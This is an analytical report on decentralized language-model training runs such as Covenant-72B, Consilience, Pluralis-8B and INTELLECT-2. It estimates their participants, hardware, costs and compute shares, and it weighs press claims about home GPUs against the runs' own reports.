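These are good reasons for caution in a first run, but the whitelist does not fit well with how Nous described the network. Psyche's documentation, *Welcome to Psyche*, presents it as a system for "collaboration between untrusted parties", and the architecture post describes a future with models that no single entity controls. On the testnet, Nous handled the problem of untrusted parties by admitting only participants it trusted. Instead of using a whitelist, the later Covenant-72B run admitted participants without approval and scored their updates.

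### A stage without an end date

Nous has always presented the whitelist as temporary. The company ended Consilience after about three and a half months. It said the run had shown that training over the internet works at this scale, and that it was now moving "from provability to performance". It planned to train several models in parallel on Psyche, including a series of small experimental models to find the best mixture of training data, and a version of Hermes 4, Nous's chatbot model, built on a 36-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company ByteDance.

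Some of these runs clearly went ahead. By November 2025, the Psyche Foundation had uploaded half a dozen 4-billion-parameter models whose names match the datasets Nous had said it would compare. The post mentions "substantial improvements" to the software since the testnet launched, but not who could join the new runs, though smaller models might have been a good opportunity to let in smaller machines.

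Nous may have planned to use home GPUs for a different kind of work. In its original announcement, it called them "the perfect place" for part of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating answers takes less memory than training and needs less coordination between machines. But in the post on the next phase, Nous still described reinforcement learning on Psyche as something that would come "eventually".

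There is little sign that the network opened after that. Nous Research's forum index shows a thread called "Psyche - Future Directions" from 9 October 2025, with no replies, and no later thread with Psyche in its title. *Psyche Network Compute Contributions*, the forum section for people who want to supply machines, gained an introductory post in February 2026, but its only discussion was still the May 2025 thread about the mining pool. This is weak evidence, because Nous could have recruited contributors elsewhere. The company also seems to have shifted its attention. It raised $90 million in October 2026, and Dina (2026) reports in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* that the money was for selling its Hermes agent to companies.

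Nous does not appear to have announced any Psyche run open to unapproved machines by December 2026, more than 22 months after it introduced the whitelist as a starting point. It never promised a date for lifting it, and the verification problem it described was real. Such a run could have taken place without an announcement from Nous, because Psyche's code is public and somebody else could have used it to start a network with different rules. But there is no evidence of permissionless training in the runs that Nous is known to have organised, and the largest of them, Consilience, was whitelisted.

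## Blockchain records: who took part in Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the strongest known example of a large permissionless training run. The company Covenant AI started the run on 12 September 2025 and published its report in March 2026. Lidin and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens without a whitelist of participants. They class Consilience and INTELLECT-1 as whitelisted runs.

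By the rule of thumb used above, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 and more than Consilience. Lidin and colleagues list Consilience at 1.2 trillion tokens, far short of the 20 trillion Nous had planned. That count implies that Consilience used an average of only about 80 H100s.

The participants in the open run, whoever they were, did a great deal of real training. Their model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023.

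### Joining without approval

The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for doing AI work. Bittensor consists of many subnets, each with its own task and rules. Covenant AI ran subnet 3, called Templar, whose task was training AI models. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), a subnet holds up to 256 participants. Miners do the work and validators score it. Each group receives 41% of the subnet's new tokens, and the subnet's owner receives the other 18%.

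Every participant occupies a numbered slot, or UID. The Bittensor statistics page *Subnet Distribution Data*, from taostats, marks the miner that will lose its slot to the next newcomer. Newcomers can therefore still join a full subnet, but each one replaces a weak performer.

According to Templar Research's *Checkpoint-One*, the organisers' progress report, a miner joined the run by creating an online storage space and posting its location on the blockchain, with a key that let everyone read the contents. Nobody at Covenant AI had to reply, so the run was more open than INTELLECT-1 or Consilience.

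The blockchain publicly records registrations, scores and rewards. It does not show who is behind each UID, what hardware they used or who paid for it.

### How Gauntlet replaced the whitelist

In place of a whitelist, Covenant AI used Gauntlet, a scoring system that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had already used to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model. In Covenant-72B, a round went roughly as follows:

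1. Each miner, or peer, received its own portion of the text, trained for 30 steps within a 20-minute window, and uploaded a compressed pseudo-gradient to its storage space.
2. A validator ran quick checks on all peers, such as whether each was still responding and whether its copy of the model matched the validator's. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, each failure multiplied part of a peer's score by 0.75, so five failures in a row would cut it to 24%.
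3. For a small sample of peers, the validator measured how much each pseudo-gradient improved the model. It computed LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D), where θ is the current model, Δ is the peer's pseudo-gradient, β sets a small step size, and L is the prediction error on a short sample of text, D. If the error fell from 2.500 to 2.496, the score was 0.004.
4. The validator made this measurement both on text assigned to the peer and on other text chosen at random. An honest peer should do better on the text it trained on. A peer that copied somebody else's update would have no such advantage.
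5. Loss scores vary a lot from one round to the next, so the validator used them only to rank the sampled peers against each other. It then updated each peer's long-term rating with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in competitive games.
6. The validator combined these results and selected at most 20 peers. Everyone downloaded the selected pseudo-gradients, averaged them and updated the model.
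7. The scores went onto the blockchain, where they determined how many tokens each peer received.

Some evidence suggests that the scoring works. In a simulation with three peers, Lidin and colleagues gave one peer twice the usual amount of text and let another fall three rounds behind. The first peer's rating soon rose above the normal peer's, and the late peer's fell below it. In the first half of the live 1.2-billion-parameter run, the model improved faster than a conventionally trained one. The team took this as a sign that the rewards had encouraged peers to process extra text or tune their settings.

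They acknowledged that, in that first version, Gauntlet might miss some malicious behaviour, and that a peer with a good record could send one very damaging update before its score fell. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues rescaled the pseudo-gradients so that no peer could dominate the average by sending an unusually large one.

### Peers and GPUs in a typical round

On average, 24.4 peers submitted work in each round, and the validator used the work of 16.9 of them. It left out about 31% of submissions.

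The cap of 20 explains some of this. But the average number of contributing peers was about three below the cap, so the validator probably rejected work in many rounds while places were still free. Lidin and colleagues give failed checks, low quality and suspected copying as reasons, but do not say how common each was. A peer could have been active for weeks, and its operator could have counted it as a participant, even if it had little effect on the model.

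The expected eight B200s per peer give a minimum for the number of GPUs:

| | Peers per round | GPUs, at eight per peer |
|---|---|---|
| Active, on average | 24.4 | 195 |
| Maximum contributing | 20 | 160 |
| Contributing, on average | 16.9 | 135 |

Some participants used more hardware than the minimum, so the true totals may have been higher. The figures also assume that nobody used less. Templar Research described the requirement as eight B200s "or equivalent" and as what a peer needed "to be competitive", which suggests that weaker machines were allowed to register. A weaker machine would have processed less text in the 20 minutes and ranked lower.

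Memory was a harder limit. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the model and the values the software tracks alongside it, or about 1,160 gigabytes for 72 billion parameters. Eight B200s have enough, with roughly 1,440 gigabytes in total, but any home GPU has far too little.

Even the higher total is small by industry standards. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, estimated that the run used about 160 chips and noted that developers train leading models on tens or hundreds of thousands. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that Templar was the largest active decentralized training network. It ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 1/300 the speed of a leading data centre.

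That comparison may overstate Templar's computing power. The run took 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes each, or 91 days without interruptions, so its 4.8 × 10²³ operations averaged only 6 × 10¹⁶ per second. Epoch AI's figure is close to the theoretical maximum of 200 B200s at 8-bit precision, which real training never reaches. With the lower average, the gap was nearly 5,000-fold.

### A shortage of peers

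The number of peers changed during the run, and at one point there were too few for the planned learning-rate schedule. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model, and developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of a run. The schedule depends on how much text the model will process in each step. One step of Covenant-72B covered about 7.9 million tokens with 20 contributing peers and 6.6 million with an average of 16.9.

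At around step 80,000, Lidin and colleagues held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps, or about a week at the usual pace, and then let it resume its decline. Otherwise, the rate would have reached its minimum before the model had been trained on enough text.

An organiser that lets anyone join cannot make participants stay, so it has to adapt to the computing power available. But the change also shows that the team controlled the training, since it decided how to respond when departing peers affected the schedule. The team later lowered another setting, the size of the update at the end of each round, when the model's progress began to level off.

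Templar Research could not stop the peers from modifying the training software, and it received only pseudo-gradients from them, so it could not count exactly how much text they processed. It estimated the total at 1.1 trillion tokens from the number of peers and the settings of its standard software, with a correction for failed uploads.

### What it cost to take part

The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, citing the Ornn Compute Price Index, gives a rental price of $2.31 per hour for a B200 in early March 2026. Eight cost $18.48 an hour, or about $440 a day. This is close to the $480 estimated above for an INTELLECT-1 server, although the newer GPUs are much faster. A peer that stayed for 91 days would have paid about $40,000. With an average of 24.4 active peers, the total would have been about $1 million.

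Prices may have been different in the autumn of 2025, when the run began, and they changed afterwards. Six weeks later the same index stood at $4.95, at which one server would have cost $950 a day.

Buying the hardware was a far bigger commitment. Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*, an anonymous commentary on the project, puts the price of eight B200s at $240,000 to $320,000.

Unlike INTELLECT-1's sponsors, Covenant-72B's peers were paid in tokens. Their income can be estimated very roughly from the subnet's payouts after the run. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, the subnet destroyed half of its miners' tokens during the run. Afterward it destroyed 95% and gave the remaining 5%, worth about $5,000 a day, to the winner of a programming contest. This implies that all the miners' tokens were worth about $100,000 a day. Half of that,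 split between 24.4 peers, is about $2,000 a day each.

The tokens were probably worth much less during most of the run, since Own Your Mind reports that the subnet's token gained 444% in March 2026. Before that rise, the same share would have been worth about $380 a day, a little less than the rent. This estimate leaves out other changes in the token's price and supply, and high-scoring peers earned more than the average. Still, it suggests that an efficient operator could cover most of its costs and perhaps make a profit, so the peers seem more like small businesses than volunteers.

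The organisers could also influence the number of participants without approving anyone, because a subnet that destroys fewer tokens pays miners more and attracts more of them. Lidin and colleagues write that they calibrated the system to keep slightly more peers active than they could use, so that a replacement was always ready.

Some peers may have rented their servers from the organiser. Covenant AI also ran Basilica, a marketplace for computing power on another Bittensor subnet, which Templar Research said it was designing with its training runs in mind. MCP Market's *Templar Miner Management*, a third-party guide for miners, includes instructions for renting GPUs there. This doesn't show that anyone in the run rented GPUs there, and Templar's miners were free to get their machines elsewhere.

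### Seventy UIDs and an unknown number of operators

Lidin and colleagues searched the blockchain and found that at least 70 UIDs had contributed to the model. They call this a lower bound on the number of distinct participants, because a UID can pass from one miner to another. If one miner holds UID 12 in October and another holds it in January, they are counted as one participant.

But the count can also be too high, because one operator can hold several UIDs. Suppose a company registers five servers as separate peers, and each trains honestly on its own text. All five can pass every test in Gauntlet, because it checks whether a peer has done useful work, which doesn't depend on who owns the server. The company then adds five to the count, or six if one server loses its slot and registers again under a different UID.

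The number of independent operators could therefore be well above or well below 70. The contributing peers, 17 on average, could have belonged to 17 companies or to three.

In the earlier paper on Gauntlet, Lidin and colleagues write that they would prefer a user with ten GPUs to run one strong peer rather than ten weak ones. To encourage this, they made rewards grow with the square of the difference between a peer's score and the lowest peer's score.

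If an operator registers two servers as separate peers and each scores 10, its reward is proportional to 10² + 10² = 200. A single peer combining both servers would need to score about 14.1 to earn as much, so combining them earns more only if the second server raises the score by more than 41%. If Covenant-72B used the same formula, an operator whose second server raised the score by less than 41% had a financial reason to register two peers.

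Counting wallets would be better than counting UIDs, because one Bittensor wallet can own several UIDs. Taostats publishes the number of miners per wallet. On one subnet's page, the top wallet had three miners and the next nine had one each. Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown for subnet 3 during the Covenant-72B run, and the Covenant-72B report tracks only UIDs.

Even that would be a count of wallets, and one person can have many. Bitcoin researchers have the same problem. Fortune (2021) reported that a study by Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar counted about 20,000 addresses attributed to Bitcoin's founder as 20,000 different people. They warned that their results probably understated how concentrated ownership was.

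### How concentrated Bittensor is

The largest study of concentration on Bittensor covers the period before Covenant-72B. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) collected daily records for 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. They looked at rewards and stake. Stake is the tokens that participants lock up, which give validators their voting power.

In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets could together control a majority of the stake.

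Rewards were much less unequal among miners, who supply the computing power, than among validators. Lui and Sun measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone receives the same amount and close to 1 if one participant receives nearly everything. Averaged across subnets, it was 0.53 for miners and 0.98 for validators. This fits an arrangement like Covenant-72B's, in which dozens of peers could train but the validator with the most stake supplied the list of peers whose work counted.

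The study also casts some doubt on whether Bittensor paid for good work. Miners' rewards correlated only weakly with validators' ratings (about 0.1 to 0.3) and more strongly with the miners' own stake (0.5 to 0.8). This may not hold for Templar, because Gauntlet was meant to reward useful training directly.

There are other reasons not to apply these figures to Covenant-72B. Bittensor changed how it distributes rewards among subnets in February 2025, and Lui and Sun ended their data there because they expected the change to affect concentration. The top 1% of 70 participants is less than one participant. Lui and Sun also work for FLock.io, which runs its own blockchain-based AI platform, so they may have had an interest in finding faults with Bittensor. But their data are public, and someone could repeat the analysis on subnet 3 for the period from September 2025 to March 2026.

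### "Commodity GPUs and regular home internet connections"

Press coverage often described a very different group of participants. Noda (2026) wrote in *Bittensor's 72B DeepSeek Moment* that 70 independent contributors had trained the model on "commodity GPUs and regular home internet connections", without a data centre. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) credits a few dozen anonymous miners, also on home connections. Both articles appeared on the blog of a company that sells services to blockchain developers.

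TAO Daily's *Templar's Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed* opens by imagining "thousands of GPUs" and later reports that participants' hardware "varied widely". Noda also quotes NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang, calling the project "a modern version of folding@home", a network in which volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers.

The report does not support most of this. The run used a couple of hundred GPUs, and B200s are data-centre chips. "Varied widely" is hard to reconcile with the common hardware minimum, although some peers did bring more. Lidin and colleagues do not say where the servers were, but most were probably in data centres, because eight B200s draw about 8 kilowatts before counting the rest of the server or its cooling.

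The mistake may come from the word "commodity". Lidin and colleagues use it for the internet links, and they calculated the communication overhead assuming that each peer downloads at no more than 500 megabits per second and uploads at no more than 110. Some homes have connections like this, but these assumed limits do not show that anyone trained from home. Own Your Mind also distinguishes commodity internet from commodity hardware, and concludes that the run was decentralized between research labs rather than individuals. Its point about hardware is sound, but there is no evidence that the peers were research labs either.

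The organisers were more careful than some of their admirers. In TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI's TGIF*, an account of a discussion between Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, and Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, the run had 20 nodes, each with a cluster of high-performance GPUs. The two founders presented consumer cards and gaming computers as a goal for later versions, in which several small machines might work together as one participant. (The same article gives the number of training tokens as 1.1 billion, too low by a factor of a thousand.)

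### The same subnet as Teutonic

Training on subnet 3 paused after Covenant-72B. In the Crusades programming contest, miners submitted code that made training more efficient, and validators ran it on their own standard servers. The miners were still anonymous and earned tokens, but they no longer supplied the computing power.

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 10 April 2026 after a dispute with Steeves, described in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. Within days, Steeves relaunched the subnet as Teutonic, with a new method. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* quotes him as saying that Templar had been limited because it "forced everyone onto the same hardware". Steeves was promoting a replacement, but he had also helped write the original system, and his description matches the report's hardware requirement.

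In Teutonic, the best model so far is called the king. Any miner can download it, train it further in private, and submit the result as a challenger. An evaluator tests both models on the same passages of text and resamples the differences in prediction error 10,000 times to estimate how much of the challenger's lead could be due to chance. The challenger becomes king only if a cautious estimate of its lead is above 0.0015. When Teutonic launched, the king's miner received all of the miners' rewards.

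The first king, on 13 April, had 0.9 billion parameters. Steeves wanted to reach 1 trillion, and BlockEden.xyz reported that the subnet had committed to a run of that size for the second half of May. The next model to appear was much smaller than that, with 8.6 billion parameters according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the page for the finished model. The contest that produced it ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026 and included 2,163 duels, of which challengers won 203. The best model was the 191st king.

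Teutonic's miners collaborate more loosely than the peers in Covenant-72B, who trained at the same time and averaged their work. A Teutonic miner works alone and passes on a finished model. About nine in ten challengers lost, and their training contributed nothing directly to the final model. The model still fits the definition of decentralized training used here if different miners in different places produced the winning versions, each building on the last. If one miner won every time, it was an ordinary private training run with publicly scored results.

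The page does not show which of these it was, because it names no miners, wallets or suppliers of computing power. The 203 victories could belong to 203 people or to a handful. Teutonic did not prescribe any hardware, training time or dataset. By the 16-byte estimate, training a model of this size takes about 140 gigabytes of memory, so a miner with a single B200 could have entered. That is a far lower barrier than eight B200s, though winning may well have required more than one.

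It is also unclear how much of the computing happened within the contest. According to the page for a later version, *Teutonic 1 Chat Preview*, the model's architecture is in the lineage of Qwen3.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. A shared architecture does not mean that anybody reused Alibaba's parameters. But the evaluator scores only the submitted model, so the duels alone could not show whether a miner had trained the king for weeks or had adapted parameters from a stronger model. If a miner had adapted them, much of the computing power behind Teutonic-I would have come from whoever trained the stronger model.

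## Open networks that accepted home computers

Anyone could join Covenant-72B, but Templar Research advised participants to bring at least eight B200s to be competitive. Other organisers have accepted contributors with a single gaming card. Pluralis Research cut its models into pieces that fit on one. Prime Intellect had contributors generate answers for a model that other machines trained. CrowdGPT chose a model small enough to fit entirely on a gaming computer.

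### Node0: one slice of the model per card

In March 2025, Alexander Long of Pluralis told Fortune (2025) about a plan to test whether a computer could train only part of a model. Pluralis tried this in public that September with Node0, a 7.5-billion-parameter model. Pluralis' *node0*, the page with the software and joining instructions, describes it as the first pretraining run open to the public on commodity hardware, "so anyone can join". Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from raw text. Participants needed an NVIDIA card with 16 gigabytes of memory, 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory (RAM) and 80 gigabytes of disk space, which many gaming computers have. They also had to identify themselves with a Hugging Face account and run an unmodified copy of the software.

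The training worked as follows:

1. Pluralis divided the model's layers, which process text one after another, into consecutive stages. Each card held one stage, and several cards held copies of the same stage.
2. A program called a trainer, which needed no GPU, sent a passage of text to a card in the first stage. The card returned an intermediate result, and the trainer passed this to a card in the next stage.
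3. The last stage produced the predictions and measured the error. The trainer then went back through the stages in reverse, so that each card could compute the gradient for its own layers.
4. Cards with the same stage averaged their gradients and updated their layers.

Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that over 1,700 "consumer-grade GPUs" around the world took part, some on connections as slow as 80 megabits per second. Trainers sent more work to the faster cards and bypassed any that dropped out. Of the known runs that trained one shared model, this is the closest to the popular picture of volunteers pooling their home computers.

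The cards did not do much training, though. Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, an overview of the company's runs, gives Node0's total as 36.6 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb used for the other runs, this took about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, which would have taken one of INTELLECT-1's eight-GPU servers six days. The average for each of the 1,700 cards was less than 10¹⁸ operations. Snewin lists the RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, at about 35.6 trillion operations per second, so a 3090 at full speed would finish an average share in under eight hours. Real training runs well below full speed, but the typical card still can't have worked for more than a few days. The figure of 1,700 probably includes every card that ever joined, many of them briefly.

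It is less clear who owned the cards. "Consumer-grade" describes a type of card, and a company can also install gaming cards in a data centre and rent them out. Pluralis linked to a guide for setting up rented machines, and the cloud company Spheron published its own guide, *Pluralis Node0-7.5B*, which lists the RTX 4090 alongside two data-centre GPUs, the A100 and H100. These guides show that people could join Node0 with rented machines, but not how many did.

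### Better records from Pluralis-8B

Pluralis published much more about its next run, Pluralis-8B, which lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. The two runs had similar models but quite different entry requirements:

| | Node0 | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.5 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text | 36.6 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Minimum GPU memory | 16 GB | 24 GB |
| Minimum RAM | 32 GB | 80 GB |
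| Download speed | Some nodes at about 80 Mbit/s | At least 200 Mbit/s |
| Location | Worldwide | In practice, North America |
| Machines over the whole run | Over 1,700 GPUs | 330 contributor nodes |

Participation was restricted to North America because Pluralis's own machines were there and a signal had to travel to the other machines and back in less than 80 milliseconds.

Avraham and colleagues also excluded the most powerful hardware. They admitted gaming cards, workstation cards and one data-centre card, the L40S, but no H100s or B200s. The system could have used these, but the team wanted to test it under the hardest conditions and show that it did not depend on data-centre GPUs. Small cards were therefore prevalent in Pluralis-8B partly because of the rules, and they might not have dominated if owners of large ones had been free to join.

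Within those rules, 55% of the 330 nodes had an RTX 4090 or 5090, the top gaming cards of their generations. Another 22% had an L40S, and the remaining 23% had professional workstation cards. The share of connected machines with these gaming cards fell from about 49% in late May to 40% in late June, by which time the L40S was the most common single model.

### Gaming cards outside the home

Several details, most of all the RAM, suggest that many of these gaming cards were not in people's homes. Half of the nodes had 504 gigabytes or more, and Avraham and colleagues found that the amount had little to do with the type of card. Ordinary desktop computers rarely have more than 256 gigabytes, whereas half a terabyte is normal for a server that a company divides among several customers. Some enthusiasts build servers at home, so the RAM doesn't prove where any one machine was, but it makes it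 unlikely that most of the 330 were people's gaming computers.

Pluralis also steered newcomers towards renting. Its *Quick Start*, written for people who had never rented a GPU, explains how to rent an RTX 4090 on the marketplace Vast.ai and recommends a machine from a North American data centre or host. It warns that "a residential-grade uplink is not enough", which is slightly overstated, since many homes have connections faster than 200 megabits per second. For people without a suitable machine, its *Requirements* names six companies that rent them, and its *Setup Guides* lists the cheapest suitable GPU at each.

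Pluralis says in its overview that each run combines GPUs in homes, machines from large cloud providers, and machines from small operators on GPU marketplaces. It gives no proportions and may find them hard to establish, because a node's graphics card and connection don't show whether its operator owns the machine.

### How many people took part in Pluralis-8B

Pluralis received requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of them at least once. The 330 nodes belonged to 176 operators, an average of nearly two each, though an operator is presumably an account and not necessarily a separate person. Pluralis allowed about 60 contributor nodes at a time and reached that limit within two days.

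Contributors' software made 3.3 million requests to join, and Pluralis's admission service rejected 99.98% of them, mostly because the run was full. The number of requests overstates demand, because the software retried automatically and only tens of addresses were active on a typical day. Still, the run had more volunteers than places. Those who got in waited a median of 5.8 hours, and two thirds of the addresses never got in.

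At around step 40,000, a large group of contributor nodes left at once. Avraham and colleagues suggest that an operator may have withdrawn, a computing provider may have had an outage, or the network may have failed. In either of the first two cases, many of the nodes belonged to one operator or were rented from one provider. The training error rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps.

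### The contributors' share of the work

Contributors' machines trained only the five middle stages of Pluralis-8B. Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone, kept four of its own nodes in each middle stage, and did all the averaging. An early Pluralis snapshot of the run's public dashboard shows the company supplying 92% of the computing power and contributors 8%. The snapshot apparently dates from about the time the run opened to the public.

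The contributors' share grew a great deal after that. Avraham and colleagues do not give a figure for the whole run, but their measurements from a stable period allow an estimate:

1. All the GPUs together had a theoretical speed of 39,749 trillion operations per second. The first and last stages, where every node belonged to Pluralis, accounted for 12,091 of this, or 30%.
2. Pluralis's nodes in those two stages had about 504 trillion each. If its 20 nodes in the middle stages were the same, they added 10,080. That leaves about 17,600 for the contributors, or 44% of the total capacity.
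3. Capacity is not the same as work. The average contributor node processed about 80 batches a minute, with 1.1 passages in each, so 60 nodes handled about 5,300 passages. The middle stages had to handle about 12,450 a minute between them. On these figures contributors did 42% of the work in the middle stages.
4. The middle stages performed about 56% of the model's arithmetic. Contributors therefore did about 0.42 × 0.56 = 24% of the whole.

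The average in step 3 gives a node that stayed for an hour the same weight as one that stayed for a month, and it may include the hours new nodes spent catching up. If the work in the middle stages had instead been proportional to capacity, the contributors' share would have been about 35%. A reasonable estimate is that contributors did a quarter to a third of the training after Pluralis opened the run. Pluralis did the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps on its own before opening it.

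Gaming cards did an even smaller share of the training, probably between 10% and 17%. They made up 40% to 49% of the contributors' connected nodes, but the L40S and workstation cards tended to process more batches. Cards in homes did an unknown fraction of the gaming cards' work.

This is still a real achievement, because small cards that joined and left during the run did useful work on a model of respectable size, alongside a core of reliable machines. The run performed 3.1 × 10²² operations, about half as many as INTELLECT-1 and nearly 20 times as many as Node0. It processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster does with a similar model. The training error also stayed close to that of a conventional run with the same compression methods, although the comparison covers only the first 27,000 steps.

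### Generating answers for somebody else's trainer

Reinforcement learning offers home computers an easier job. Developers use it after pretraining to improve a model's reasoning, and most of the work consists of generating answers. A distributed version goes roughly like this:

1. The trainer, which in this setting is a GPU or a group of GPUs, publishes the current version of the model.
2. Contributors' machines, called inference workers, download it and generate several answers to each of many problems.
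3. A program scores the answers, for example by checking whether the final number is right.
4. The trainer changes the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely, and publishes a new version.

The workers never exchange anything with each other, and they only need enough memory to run the model. If a worker disappears, the trainer just receives fewer answers.

Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2 in 2025, starting from QwQ-32B, a finished reasoning model by Alibaba. Gabriel, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe it as the first globally distributed reinforcement learning run for a 32-billion-parameter model, with a changing "swarm of permissionless compute contributors". One program sent new versions of the model from the training nodes to the workers, and another checked the answers that the "untrusted inference workers" sent back.

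That phrase indicates that the network was open only to workers. Because a worker sends only answers, the organiser can check them before they affect the model. A training node changes the parameters themselves, and Gabriel and colleagues do not describe training nodes as "untrusted". Prime Intellect most likely ran those nodes itself or had a partner run them.

The company's other descriptions make this distinction less clear. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2*, the page for the finished model, attributes the training run to "permissionless GPU resources contributed by the community". *INTELLECT-2 Release* likewise describes training "across" a swarm of contributors. A reader could easily conclude that strangers' computers had updated the model.

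It is also uncertain how many contributors used home GPUs. Prime Intellect promised a mixture of hardware in its launch post, and Clark counted 18 contributors soon after the start, but neither the post nor the count shows what machines they had. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes, so a contributor would have needed several gaming cards or a compressed copy of the model.

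### Fourteen Macs and one B200

A later experiment at Pluralis divided the work the same way. In *RL Post-Training on Macs* (Miahi, 2026), 14 Apple computers in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto generated answers for an 8.3-billion-parameter model, while a single B200 GPU on another continent did all the updating. The model was trained to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers, and its first-attempt accuracy on unseen questions rose from 29% to 63%.

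The Macs were ordinary machines on ordinary connections. One was Miahi's MacBook, with 18 gigabytes of memory, which generated eight answers at a time while Miahi kept using it. The trainer published a new version of the model about every ten minutes. A full copy was 9 gigabytes, but a typical update was only 82 megabytes because the Macs stored each parameter at such low precision that few of the stored values changed between versions.

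Miahi writes that generating answers often takes more than 90% of the time in this kind of reinforcement learning. Contributors can therefore do most of the computing in such a run while one machine makes every change to the model. Fourteen Macs were enough to keep the B200 busy, so adding more would have required a larger trainer.

This was a technical demonstration, not an open network. Miahi describes no public invitation and does not say who owned the other 13 Macs. Seven of the 14 were in Zurich, so there may have been far fewer owners than machines.

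### SYNTHETIC-2, INTELLECT-3 and RL Swarm

Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 (2025), another well-known project, used contributors' GPUs to generate worked solutions to problems for a public dataset. The solutions were useful for training later models, but the contributors didn't train a model during the project, so its GPU count can't be compared with Node0's.

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting, even though it used reinforcement learning again. The INTELLECT series as a whole is therefore not evidence that community training grew steadily. The change doesn't show that the open approach had failed, since a company with access to a large cluster may find centralized training faster and easier to manage.

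In the original design of RL Swarm, a network that the start-up Gensyn opened in 2025, each participant runs and updates their own model. Participants share their answers so that each model can learn from the others' attempts, but they do not combine their changes into one set of parameters. If 10,000 nodes join and each trains a model with half a billion parameters, the result is 10,000 small models, each trained on one machine with some help from the others' answers.

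The number of registered nodes in RL Swarm therefore doesn't measure the compute that went into a shared model. In this design, that compute could be zero. Like the number of UIDs on Bittensor, the node count also doesn't show how many people took part. Comparing RL Swarm with the other runs would require the hours each node worked and some measure of how much the shared answers improved the models.

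Gensyn's *GPT@home* examines whether a crowd could train a large neural network the way volunteers' computers search for extraterrestrial signals or simulate proteins. SETI@home, the best-known example of volunteer computing, drew on more than 5 million computers. Volunteer computing works well when each computer can finish its piece without waiting for the others. Computers can generate a model's answers this way, but they normally have to wait for one another when updating a shared model.

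### CrowdGPT's small model

CrowdGPT, a project for training a language model on gaming computers, had released its first design by December 2026. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* describes a model with about 657 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of Node0. At 16 bytes per parameter, training it takes roughly 10.5 gigabytes of memory plus some working space, so one mid-range gaming card can hold the whole model.

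CrowdGPT released Crowd-v1 with random parameters so that everyone's software would have the same starting point and users could train the model together. This community training is still a plan, with no results yet. Someone will also have to merge the users' work and distribute the current version, and that role could be as central as any in the larger runs.

### Hardware, model size and kind of work

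Organisers asked for servers with eight data-centre GPUs when every participant had to train a complete model of 10 billion parameters or more, as in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. They accepted much smaller machines when the model was tiny, when each machine held only part of the model, or when the machines generated answers. The parameter count alone therefore doesn't reliably show whether home computers can take part.

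Covenant-72B took about 16 times as many total training operations as Pluralis-8B and about 300 times as many as Node0. Pluralis raised its hardware requirements between its two runs, and the second run completed nearly 20 times as much training with about a fifth as many machines. Pluralis had also improved its software, so the stricter requirements explain only part of the increase.

These are only a handful of runs, and their organisers chose the rules for different reasons. None of them has published the share of computing done on home computers, which is the figure that would matter most here. One can estimate an upper limit for Pluralis-8B, but even that would be guesswork for Node0 and INTELLECT-2.

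### "Our general goal"

The organisers answer most of these reservations by saying that the technology is at an early stage. Avraham and colleagues describe their "general goal" as a protocol that runs without central coordination, and they have specific changes in mind. For example, their compression method roughly halved the size of the first stage, which could allow contributors to run that stage too.

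They also expect larger models to suit slow connections better. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data each card has to send but quadruples the calculation it has to do, so it has more time to send each piece. But more stages would need more coordination, and adding copies of each stage would make the copies drift further apart. That drift was one reason Pluralis did not simply add more machines to the last stage.

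In September 2026, Pluralis tested a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens, and this time participants' machines passed intermediate results directly to each other instead of through central trainers. But its more recent joining instructions, *Running Agora*, still require download speeds of 200 megabits per second, now with 100 for uploads, and newcomers still have to wait in an authorization queue.

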